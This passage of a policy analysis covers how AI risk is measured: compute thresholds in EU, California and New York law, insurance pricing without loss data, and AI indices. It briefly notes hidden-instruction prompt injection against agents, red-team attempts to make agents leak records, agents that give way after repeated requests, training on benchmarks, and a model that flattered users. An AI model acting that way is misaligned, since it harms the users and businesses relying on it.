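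Even with that many reports, NASA warns against using them to calculate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Aviation's accident rates come from a separate record of crashes, which operators must report, divided by flight hours or departures. The confidential reports help explain why things go wrong. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database for AI at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's. It could help engineers and writers of safety standards fairly soon, but an insurer would still need mandatory reports and a measure of exposure to calculate a rate.

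An AI version would also have to define a near miss. Planes rarely pass too close together, and everyone involved recognises it when they do. An AI company may block thousands of harmful requests a day, and if each one counts, the total mostly measures how many people tried. AIUC's proposal to the Financial Stability Board is more useful because it would record which control stopped the loss and how long detection took. This would distinguish a request that the first filter blocked from an unauthorised payment that an employee happened to notice an hour later.

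Companies would also need a reason to record near misses. Pilots report theirs because doing so protects them. But an AI developer facing wrongful death suits has a reason not to keep such records, since a plaintiff's lawyer could demand them and use them to argue that the company knew about the danger.

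## Training computation as a legal threshold for AI

Incident counts come too late for a law meant to apply before a model harms anyone. The European Union, California and New York rely instead on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and more operations have generally produced more capable models. But legislators who use the number as an indicator of danger assume that computation produces capability and that capability produces risk.

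### Counting the operations

To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of text through it and keeps adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which AI chips do at a known speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain this formula:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

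Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, and the guidelines use 50 per cent in their examples. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. Each can do 989 trillion operations a second, so:

20,000 × 5,184,000 × 989 trillion × 0.5 = 5.1 × 10^25

This run would pass 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, on its twelfth day. It would take about 117 days to reach 10^26, the threshold in California and New York.

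A second method uses the model's size and the amount of text, measured in tokens (word fragments):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

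Under the guidelines, a developer may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. It could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, below the EU threshold, for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25.

### The EU, California and New York

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law then treats it as posing systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training computation before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold.

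Because the presumption can be wrong, a developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, without proposing a new law, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as it stood in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission can also inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

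California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Some of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definitions are to be updated annually, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same computation threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

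Both states had earlier tried to combine the computation threshold with a cost threshold. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York's original act had a similar test, which legislators replaced with California's revenue test in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The change was sensible because a cost test depends on chip prices. If the rental price of chips falls by a quarter, a $120 million training run becomes a $90 million one and falls outside the law, although the model is the same.

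### How many models pass

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, which identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations up to about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. The number must be higher by now. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that as of April 2026 tens more models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

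Epoch rates its estimates as precise for only nine of the 33 models. Many developers publish too little to calculate a figure, so Epoch estimated the computation for several models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, which placed the model above the EU threshold, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. The method is also somewhat circular, because it infers computation from capability, while legislators use computation as a proxy for capability.

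The number of models above the legal thresholds will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. For the 10^26 threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If it stayed that size, Kumar and Manning's forecast would mean between three and eight models per person.

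### Why legislators chose computation

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), lists four advantages of using training computation as a threshold. Computation can be estimated before training starts, because a developer has to book its chips months ahead, whereas a test of capability needs a finished model. It tracks capability, at least roughly. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Finally, an outsider such as a cloud provider can potentially check the figure without seeing the model.

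Training computation is also harder to dispute than a test score. A model can't behave differently because its operations are being counted, and there are no test questions to leak. Developers can't buy a favourable figure, whereas rating agencies could sell favourable grades once regulators had given ratings legal force.

The AI Act was also supposed to measure capability directly. It refers to "indicators and benchmarks" for judging whether a model is among the most advanced, but leaves the Commission to specify them. According to the 2025 guidelines, only thresholds based on computation can trigger the duty to notify until the Commission does so. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the computation threshold a priority for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*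 (2026). The EU therefore still relies on training computation, and a capability index like the one Epoch publishes remains only a possible replacement.

### Capable models below the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 could be matched with 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026, a quarter of the EU threshold. The largest training runs have also grown. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, 46 times the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses some models as capable as the best of 2023 and covers others far less capable than today's best.

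Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous when models trained with less computation acquire it, so the threshold should fall. If the danger lies in abilities that nobody has seen before, only the leading models matter and the threshold should rise. The AI Act fits the second view, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The California Legislature was less sure, and its *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

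Computation used to run a model after training doesn't count towards the threshold. Reasoning models use much more of it than older models did, and a user can also run a model many times. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and the user can recognise a correct answer, 50 attempts will produce at least one correct answer 99.5 per cent of the time. These extra attempts don't add to the model's training computation, so its legal position doesn't change.

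*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, is probably the biggest gap. The EU guidelines count the operations used to generate private training text, but not those used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 operations at about two per parameter per token. A smaller model with 70 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including these, which takes another 4.2 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 6.2 × 10^24, below the threshold even if training the larger model took 10^26. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, but the California definition that replaced it has no such clause.

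### Developers count their own operations

A developer estimates its own total and decides whether to notify the Commission. Near the threshold, that decision can depend on how it classifies its work. The guidelines count the computation used to generate text that the developer discarded when selecting the best samples, but not the computation used in failed experiments in generating text. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run, 1.6 × 10^24 on generating text and 0.8 × 10^24 on fine-tuning, for a total of 1.04 × 10^25. If it classifies half of the text generation as a failed experiment, the total drops to 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, and the duties no longer apply.

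Large lies would be harder to get away with, because a training run leaves chip invoices and electricity bills, and many employees know about it. A bank's LIBOR submission, by contrast, was often just an opinion. Erben and colleagues suggest checking the two methods of calculation against each other, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. A developer that fails to notify can be fined only if someone finds out, and the last two measures would also help to uncover undeclared training runs, which checking submitted figures can't do.

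### The first-filter defence

Defenders of the threshold accept most of these criticisms. The Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy", and Erben and colleagues recommend using it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine properly. On this view, misclassifying some models matters little, because developers can contest a wrong inclusion and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

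This is a good defence of a threshold that someone keeps up to date. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 25 have a numerical estimate. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered about a dozen of those in mid-2025, plus some of the eight without an estimate, which is close to what Erben and colleagues wanted. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two of the 25. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. The longer it stays there, the more of its time the Commission will spend on models that don't need its attention.

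The law could instead cover the 20 models trained with the most operations, so its threshold would never go out of date. But whether a model was covered would then depend on what the developer's rivals did, so the developer could no longer know before training. That certainty was one of the main reasons for choosing computation.

The defence is weaker for California and New York. Their definitions contain no procedure for contesting the compute count or for adding a model below the threshold, so the threshold is the only filter apart from the revenue test.

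### The unpublished US framework

A US executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the framework is. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

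Testing a finished model is in principle better than counting the operations used to train it, since a good test would catch a distilled model or an unusually efficient one. But outsiders can't judge whether the government's tests are good. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished its AI evaluation framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

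By early November, the White House's cyber office had withheld all 30 of its records on the AI testing framework, citing national security (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In June, the administration had reportedly already told the federal body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing reports on what the leading ones can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

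A developer in Europe can do the multiplication above and learn, before it pays for training, whether the law will presume that its model poses systemic risk. If the Commission plans to reject the developer's arguments, the developer gets a draft of the decision, access to its file and written reasons. A developer that hasn't seen the American framework can't prepare for the tests, tell which result would delay its model's release, or show that a rival with a similar model got easier treatment. Agencies that wanted the SEC to recognise their credit ratings were once in much the same position, because the SEC had published no standard for them to meet.

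*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the secret rules, while the preview largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can test its model and fix whatever would fail before submitting it, but a smaller competitor that hasn't seen them has to submit without that preparation. Businesses that want to use new models early face similar uncertainty. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes confusion over the "trusted partner" programme, which gives some companies access before the public.

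The administration has a fair argument for keeping its test tasks secret. If the tests measure hacking ability, publishing the tasks would let developers train their models on them and might help attackers. But Gray Swan hides its tasks and still publishes its scores. The government could similarly keep its tasks secret while publishing which abilities it tests, what result delays a release, who decides and how a developer can appeal.

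## How insurers price AI risk without loss data

Underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price, need to know how often claims will occur (frequency), how much each will cost (severity) and how likely many policyholders are to claim at once (correlation). For house fires, they can estimate all three from decades of claims. For AI, they have only a few years of lawsuits and news reports, so they charge extra for what they don't know.

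### The price of not knowing

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies a policy that pays $1 million if the company's AI agent causes a serious loss. It expects ten claims a year, so the expected cost is $10,000 per policy. It must also be able to pay in a very bad year, which EU insurance law defines as one that comes once in 200. Investors supply the money for claims beyond the expected ten, and suppose they want 10 per cent a year for putting it at risk. Ignoring running costs:

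premium = expected cost per policy + (10% × investors' money at risk) ÷ number of policies

| What the insurer believes | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Investors' money at risk | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annual chance of a claim is 1%, and claims are independent | 19 | $9 million | $10,900 |
| The chance is either 0.4% (probability three quarters) or 2.8% (probability one quarter) | 39 | $29 million | $12,900 |
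| The chance is 0.8%, but there is also a 1% chance each year that one faulty model causes 200 extra claims | 208 | $198 million | $29,800 |

The expected number of claims is ten in every row. Not knowing the claim rate adds $2,000 to the premium, and a fault that many clients share adds almost $19,000. Insurers usually reduce the margin they charge above the expected cost by selling more policies. With 10,000 clients, that margin would fall from $900 to less than $300 if the insurer knew the claim rate, but only from $2,900 to about $2,100 if it didn't. It would not fall at all if the shared fault still hit a fifth of the clients.

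A high price can also drive away the customers with the lowest risk. Suppose 750 careful companies have the 0.4 per cent rate and 250 careless ones have the 2.8 per cent rate, and the insurer can't tell them apart. A careful company expects to lose $4,000 a year and may well refuse to pay over $10,000 to insure against it. If all the careful companies leave, the insurer can expect to pay out $28,000 a year on each remaining policy. An underwriter would therefore value a test that separates the two groups, even if it didn't measure either rate exactly.

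### Silent cover, exclusions and new policies

Many insurers have already taken on AI risk without charging for it. If a law firm relies on a court case that a model invented, the client's claim may fall under the firm's professional negligence policy, which doesn't mention AI. This is "silent" cover, as when a property policy pays for a cyber loss. As of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies, according to a report by Trout and colleagues for the insurance startup AIUC. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

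Insurers are now excluding AI from liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. The standard form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, so it covers both a program that drafts leaflets and an agent that moves money. Trout and colleagues think exclusions are prudent, but point out that insurers learn nothing about AI losses from them.

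A small group of specialists sells explicit cover for AI risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers focus on different threats. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for models whose accuracy declines as the world changes. Armilla, which works through the Lloyd's market, emphasises false answers and broader liability, and Coalition emphasises deepfake fraud. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public material named it. The policy wording could be narrower, so they treat their count as an upper limit.

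Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover per client and requires clients to give warranties about how they govern their AI, according to mablong's newsletter post *Underwriting the state*. The warranties protect the insurer if a client has exaggerated its safeguards, but a company could pay for cover and then have a claim denied because its warranties were inaccurate.

### What underwriters use instead of claims

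The cheapest substitute for a claims history is a questionnaire, which the insurer writes and the applicant fills in, usually once a year. It might ask whether an agent recommends payments or makes them, and who can stop it. A good question is whether the agent reads untrusted text, sees private data and can send messages outside the company, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document to exploit an agent that does all three. Trout and colleagues warn that applicants often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

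A certificate shifts some of the checking to outsiders. AIUC launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025 and revises it every quarter. To qualify, an agent must reach set scores in standardised tests, which evaluators repeat quarterly. To limit false answers, for example, the standard prescribes citations that users can see and filters that check answers against source documents, and it requires a third party to test the result. ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention false answers. NIST's equivalent framework recommends safeguards but requires none.

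Companies presumably pay for their own AIUC-1 certificates, as bond issuers pay for their credit ratings, and AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance. Unlike a rating agency, an insurer loses money if it approves a bad risk, but this incentive to be careful is weaker if another insurer pays the claims. Trout and two co-authors disclose in their comparison of the standards that they work for AIUC.

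Underwriters can also use a red team, a group that attacks a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The insurer, or a firm that it or the client hires, might try to make a customer service agent leak personal records or approve a false refund. The test shows the worst outcome the testers managed to cause in the time they had, so it is closer to a lower limit on the severity of a loss, although Trout and colleagues argue that it sets an upper limit. They also note that an agent that refuses a harmful request at first often complies by the tenth message.

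For frequency, Trout and colleagues propose performance tests, which run the client's own agent on typical tasks and count the failures. The result goes into a pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

"Exposure" is how much the client uses the agent. "System" adjusts for the agent's design, "sector" adjusts for the client's industry, and "accumulation" raises the premium to allow for correlated losses. Suppose a wrong payment costs $20,000, tests suggest the agent makes one in every 100,000 transactions, and it handles 500,000 transactions a year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for banking and 1.3 for accumulation gives $156,000. With a profit margin of 20 per cent of the premium, the insurer charges $195,000.

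The failure rate of one in 100,000 is hard to establish. If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate the premium would be $19.5 million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, on tasks that closely resemble the client's real work.

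Armilla says in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that it bases its underwriting on measurements of model performance, controls and governance. But nobody appears to have published a study that links questionnaires, AIUC-1 certificates, red-team results or test scores to AI claims. Trout and colleagues expect the first years of auditing to reveal which controls reduce losses and which tests predict them, which implies that insurers don't know yet. In fire insurance, by contrast, the Insurance Services Office scores American communities' fire protection from 0 to 105.5, and property insurers charge less where the score is high. The scoring system descends from one introduced in 1915, so insurers have had a century of fires to check it against.

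### Gallagher Re's objections to AI benchmarks

Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, argued in June 2026 that AI benchmarks were "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). It said many scores are too close to the maximum to separate good risks from bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95 per cent on a popular set of science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98 per cent on a programming test. Gallagher Re also said that a high-scoring model can still invent facts or make inconsistent decisions, and that developers increasingly train models on the tests.

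It objects that tuning models to the same narrow tests may make them more alike, and so more likely to fail together. An insurer that gave discounts for high scores on those tests could then encourage the correlated losses it fears most.

Harder tests would better separate models whose scores are now crowded together, and Gallagher Re sees early progress at Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis. Running the full Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, far less than the premium on a large policy. But the index measures only the model, and a client's claims also depend on the software, data and human checks around it.

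Gallagher Re is also concerned about models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model can find and exploit software flaws. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) quotes Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, as saying, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wants wider access.

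Pocock's statement is too strong for most AI policies. A typical client can't use a restricted model either, and an insurer can test the agent that the client does use. Restricted models matter more for cyber insurance, because attackers may soon have something just as capable. The institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same hacking tests. Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. If those data are right, cyber insurers' claims records are out of date, regardless of who can test Mythos.

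Insurers can still price the risk of a model they can't test if they add a margin for uncertainty like the one in the table. Pocock expects them to do this, and warns that they may also treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. That would push clients towards the same few models.

### Many clients, one fault

Three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60 per cent of the computing. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions, a problem that affected everyone using that version in the same week. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion in losses (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they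 cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

Trout and colleagues say most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider on standby, which helps if the main one goes down. Researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen think this offers less protection than it appears to. In a November 2026 study, described in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), they separate concentration risk, where many companies depend on one supplier, from correlation risk, where different systems make similar mistakes because they learned from similar data. Suppose two banks use models from different developers to screen loan applications, and both models approve the same type of forged document. Neither supplier has had an outage, and switching to the other bank's model wouldn't help.

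The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that such failures could spread across entire industries. Its evidence is 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and it does not estimate how often these failures happen or what they cost. It gives underwriters a good reason to ask which models and data a client's systems share with other clients' systems, but it does not provide a figure for the accumulation loading.

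More years of claims might not supply that number either. In a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, the broker Lockton Re and Armilla called loss history an unreliable indicator of systemic AI risk. In the table's example, the chance of ten straight years without the shared fault is about 90 per cent. In such a run, an insurer would see about eight claims a year and might conclude that its $29,800 premium was far too high.

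For now, insurers mostly protect themselves with low limits and by excluding losses that begin with the model's developer. To enforce the exclusion, they must work out whether the model or the client's own software caused the loss, perhaps by running the same request on the model alone. Trout and colleagues say insurers often can't determine this without proper logs. The exclusion also leaves clients without cover for the failures they can least control.

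### Can tests stand in for claims?

Trout and colleagues think forward-looking tests can substitute for claims data until insurers have enough of it. Agents improve so quickly that an average based on old claims would describe agents that companies no longer use. A test examines the client's current system, and two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates.

Insurers' best precedent for pricing AI risk is nuclear power. Early nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from and relied heavily on engineers' inspections. They estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which later proved to be the right order of magnitude, whereas a US government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. The comparison with AI is weak, though, because an inspector could return to the same reactor for decades, while an AI agent may run on a different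 model by the next renewal. An estimate of the right order of magnitude could also be too imprecise to distinguish 0.4 per cent from 2.8 per cent.

The insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw a pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to measure and improve their clients' security. Trout and colleagues themselves report much of the evidence for this view. Cyber insurers did not share claims data with one another and defined basic terms differently, and insurance covers only 28 per cent of an insured company's losses in the average breach.

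Trout and colleagues reply that some cyber insurers do much better than others. Between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers in the share of premiums paid out in claims grew from 53 to 74 percentage points. They credit security requirements and careful selection of clients. But any yearly ranking of insurers will have a best quarter, even if luck decides who is in it. It would be better evidence if the same insurers stayed near the top, and the report names only two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, whose results fit the pattern. Insurers can probably use tests to justify a discount for a careful client sooner than they can use them to set the basic premium.

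CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the government to supply some of what insurers lack. It proposes an AI incident database at NIST, a working group of state insurance regulators on exclusion forms, and licensed independent organisations to verify AI systems. It also proposes a federal backstop, introduced in stages and modelled on the scheme for nuclear accidents. Under that scheme, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs losses above that. A backstop would lower premiums the most, because it would limit the correlated losses that insurers must hold so much capital to cover.

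### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors could bear some of the largest losses by buying catastrophe bonds, as they already do for storms. Reti and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also contributed to the AIUC report, have proposed such bonds for AI. One attraction is that a bond's price would indicate how likely investors think a disaster is. If a bond paid 8 percentage points a year more than a safe investment and a disaster would wipe it out, the implied chance of disaster would be about 8 per cent a year. As with credit spreads, investors' actual estimate would probably be well below that.

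Trout and colleagues doubt that a bond market could replace underwriting. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would still have to assess the risk before investors bought the bonds. AI Frontiers, an online publication, makes the related point that bond investors also estimate risk from past damage. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover.

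The bonds would also need a trigger that both sides could check. Outages are easy to time, as they are for existing cloud bonds, but an outage is only one of the things that could go wrong. A trigger based on the insurance industry's total AI losses would need a compiler and an agreed rule for which losses belong to one event, and neither exists for AI. A bond that paid according to a developer's own legal bills could lock up investors' money for years while courts decided the cases. The developer would also have to show investors that its model had caused the disaster while denying this in court.

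For an extreme event, the contract could name a type of harm and a minimum amount of damage, then ask an independent panel whether an AI system caused it, much as a committee rules on defaults for credit default swaps. The panel would need access to the developer's logs and a rule for cases where a person caused the harm with a model's help. A bond could avoid the question of cause by paying out whenever a cyberattack did more than, say, $10 billion of damage, whether or not AI was involved. Investors would then charge for the risk of any large cyberattack, so the price would be a much weaker measure of AI risk.

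## What an AI index would need for each kind of use

The first five measures in this table come from finance and insurance, and the last five concern AI.

| Measure | Quantity | Input data | Rule | Administrator | Users, and what happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIX | Expected share price volatility over 30 days | Option quotes | Public formula | Cboe | Traders and supervisors; Cboe repeats the last value |
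| Breakeven inflation | Inflation rate at which two bonds earn the same | Treasury yields, CPI | One yield minus another | None for the rate, BLS for the CPI | Central banks; a formula replaces a missing CPI |
| Credit spreads | Extra yield on bonds that might default | Bond prices, some estimated, and ratings | Published method with a pricing model | ICE, Moody's and others | Funds and forecasters; ICE staff may apply judgement |
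| LIBOR | Banks' cost of unsecured borrowing | Banks' own estimates | Trimmed average | A bankers' trade body, then ICE | Lenders and swap traders; few contracts had a workable fallback |
| Catastrophe loss indices | Insurers' total loss from one event | Insurers' reports | Scaling up, with some judgement | PCS, PERILS | Reinsurance buyers and investors; late estimates delay payment |
| AI capability indices | Performance on chosen tests | Test scores | Statistical model or fixed weights | Epoch AI, METR, Artificial Analysis | Buyers and forecasters; METR withholds figures it can't support |
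| Chatbot Arena | Which answers visitors prefer | Votes | Bradley–Terry model | Arena | Developers and buyers; new votes gradually correct a score |
| AI incident counts | Reported harm involving AI | Mostly news articles | Editors or language models decide | AIID, OECD | Researchers and journalists; duplicates can stay in the count |
| Training computation | Operations used to train a model | Developers' own records | Multiplication | None; developers do the sum | Legislators; the EU can add or release a model |
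| Underwriting measures | A client's likely AI losses | Questionnaires, audits, tests | Each insurer's own | Each insurer | Insurers; low limits and exclusions contain mistakes |

### What the trusted measures share

Institutions still use all of the first five measures except LIBOR, which they trusted for about 25 years. The other four start mostly from data that exist for some other purpose. Dealers quote option prices because they want to trade options, and insurers record claims because they have to pay them. Distorting such data means risking money on a bad trade or reporting a figure that conflicts with a company's accounts. Banks gave their LIBOR answers only so that LIBOR could be calculated, so a false answer cost a bank nothing, and an AI insurer's questionnaire has the same weakness.

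The four also have long records. The VIX goes back to 1990, American loss totals to 1949 and Moody's yields to 1919, so users can see how each behaved in earlier crises. METR's series on AI starts in 2019.

The four differ a good deal in other respects. Cboe profits from the VIX, insurers own most of PERILS, and nobody administers the breakeven rate. The VIX formula requires no judgement, while the staff who compile American storm losses can cut a total by hundreds of millions of dollars because they think it is too high. An AI index could therefore have a commercial owner or use some judgement and still become reference data.

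### Trading and trust

An index can become trusted before anyone trades on it. Newspapers quoted the VIX for eleven years before anyone could buy a VIX future. American insurers had used industry loss totals for more than 40 years when the Chicago exchange launched options on them, and they kept using the totals after the options failed. Trading also doesn't guarantee that an index is accurate, even though traders lose money when it is wrong and so have a reason to check it. LIBOR had more money riding on it than the other measures and was the most manipulated.

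The idea treats two kinds of trading as one. Trading the thing an index measures, such as share options or overnight loans, produces input data. Trading contracts that pay according to the index gives people a reason to check it and also a reason to move it. LIBOR had very little of the first kind and $300 trillion of the second. The VIX has plenty of both, and the disputes about it concern times when option trading was thin or concentrated in a single auction.

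AI risk has neither, and futures on an AI index would add only the second kind, repeating LIBOR's mistake. The loss totals are a better model, because insurers already needed them before anyone wrote contracts on them.

### Methodology

The administrator first has to define the quantity precisely enough that two people counting separately would get the same answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators do this before they run any test and state what they leave out. An incident index could count, for example, "losses above $10,000 that a business suffered because an AI agent took an action nobody had authorised". None of the four losses that CSIS grouped together as AI failures would qualify. Air Canada's was too small, staff at Arup made the payments themselves, and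 the other two concerned published text and copied books. An index this narrow would miss most of what worries the public, but two insurers using it could agree on which losses to count.

The definition also has to cover the whole system. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, the non-profit consortium MLCommons says a bank needs to check the model together with its tools, controls and workflow. Each result should therefore name the version tested and carry an expiry date, which is sensible for products that can change between insurance renewals. The network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems, but UK AISI calls how to do so an open question.

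An incident index also needs exposure data to turn its count into a rate. AIUC suggested that financial firms record the largest transaction an agent can make, how many institutions share its model, and how long staff would need to reverse its mistakes. Those figures would help an insurer estimate severity and correlation, but they don't include the denominator, such as the number of payments agents make. Only the firms that run the agents, or their suppliers, know that number.

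When the method changes, the administrator should run both versions side by side for a while. Suppose a model scores 60 on the old version of an index and 48 on the new one, and a better model then scores 54 on the new one. The linked score for the better model is:

60 × 54 ÷ 48 = 67.5

Without the overlap, the index would seem to fall from 60 to 54 while AI was improving. Linking the versions through only one model is unreliable, because that model might happen to be bad at the new tests. If ten models took both versions and the ratios between their old and new scores differed widely, the two versions would be measuring different things, and the administrator would have to say so and start a new series.

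Every value also needs a published margin of error. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, a NIST publication recommends a family of statistical models that, if specified correctly, can quantify the uncertainty in AI benchmark scores more precisely than the simpler methods most evaluators use. Margins of error for incident counts are simpler to calculate, but they are wider.

### What eight incidents can show

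Suppose an index records 8 serious incidents in a year. If incidents happen independently, the 95 per cent interval for the true annual rate runs from about 3.5 to 15.8. At the lower rate, a year would have 8 or more incidents only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the higher rate, it would have 8 or fewer equally rarely.

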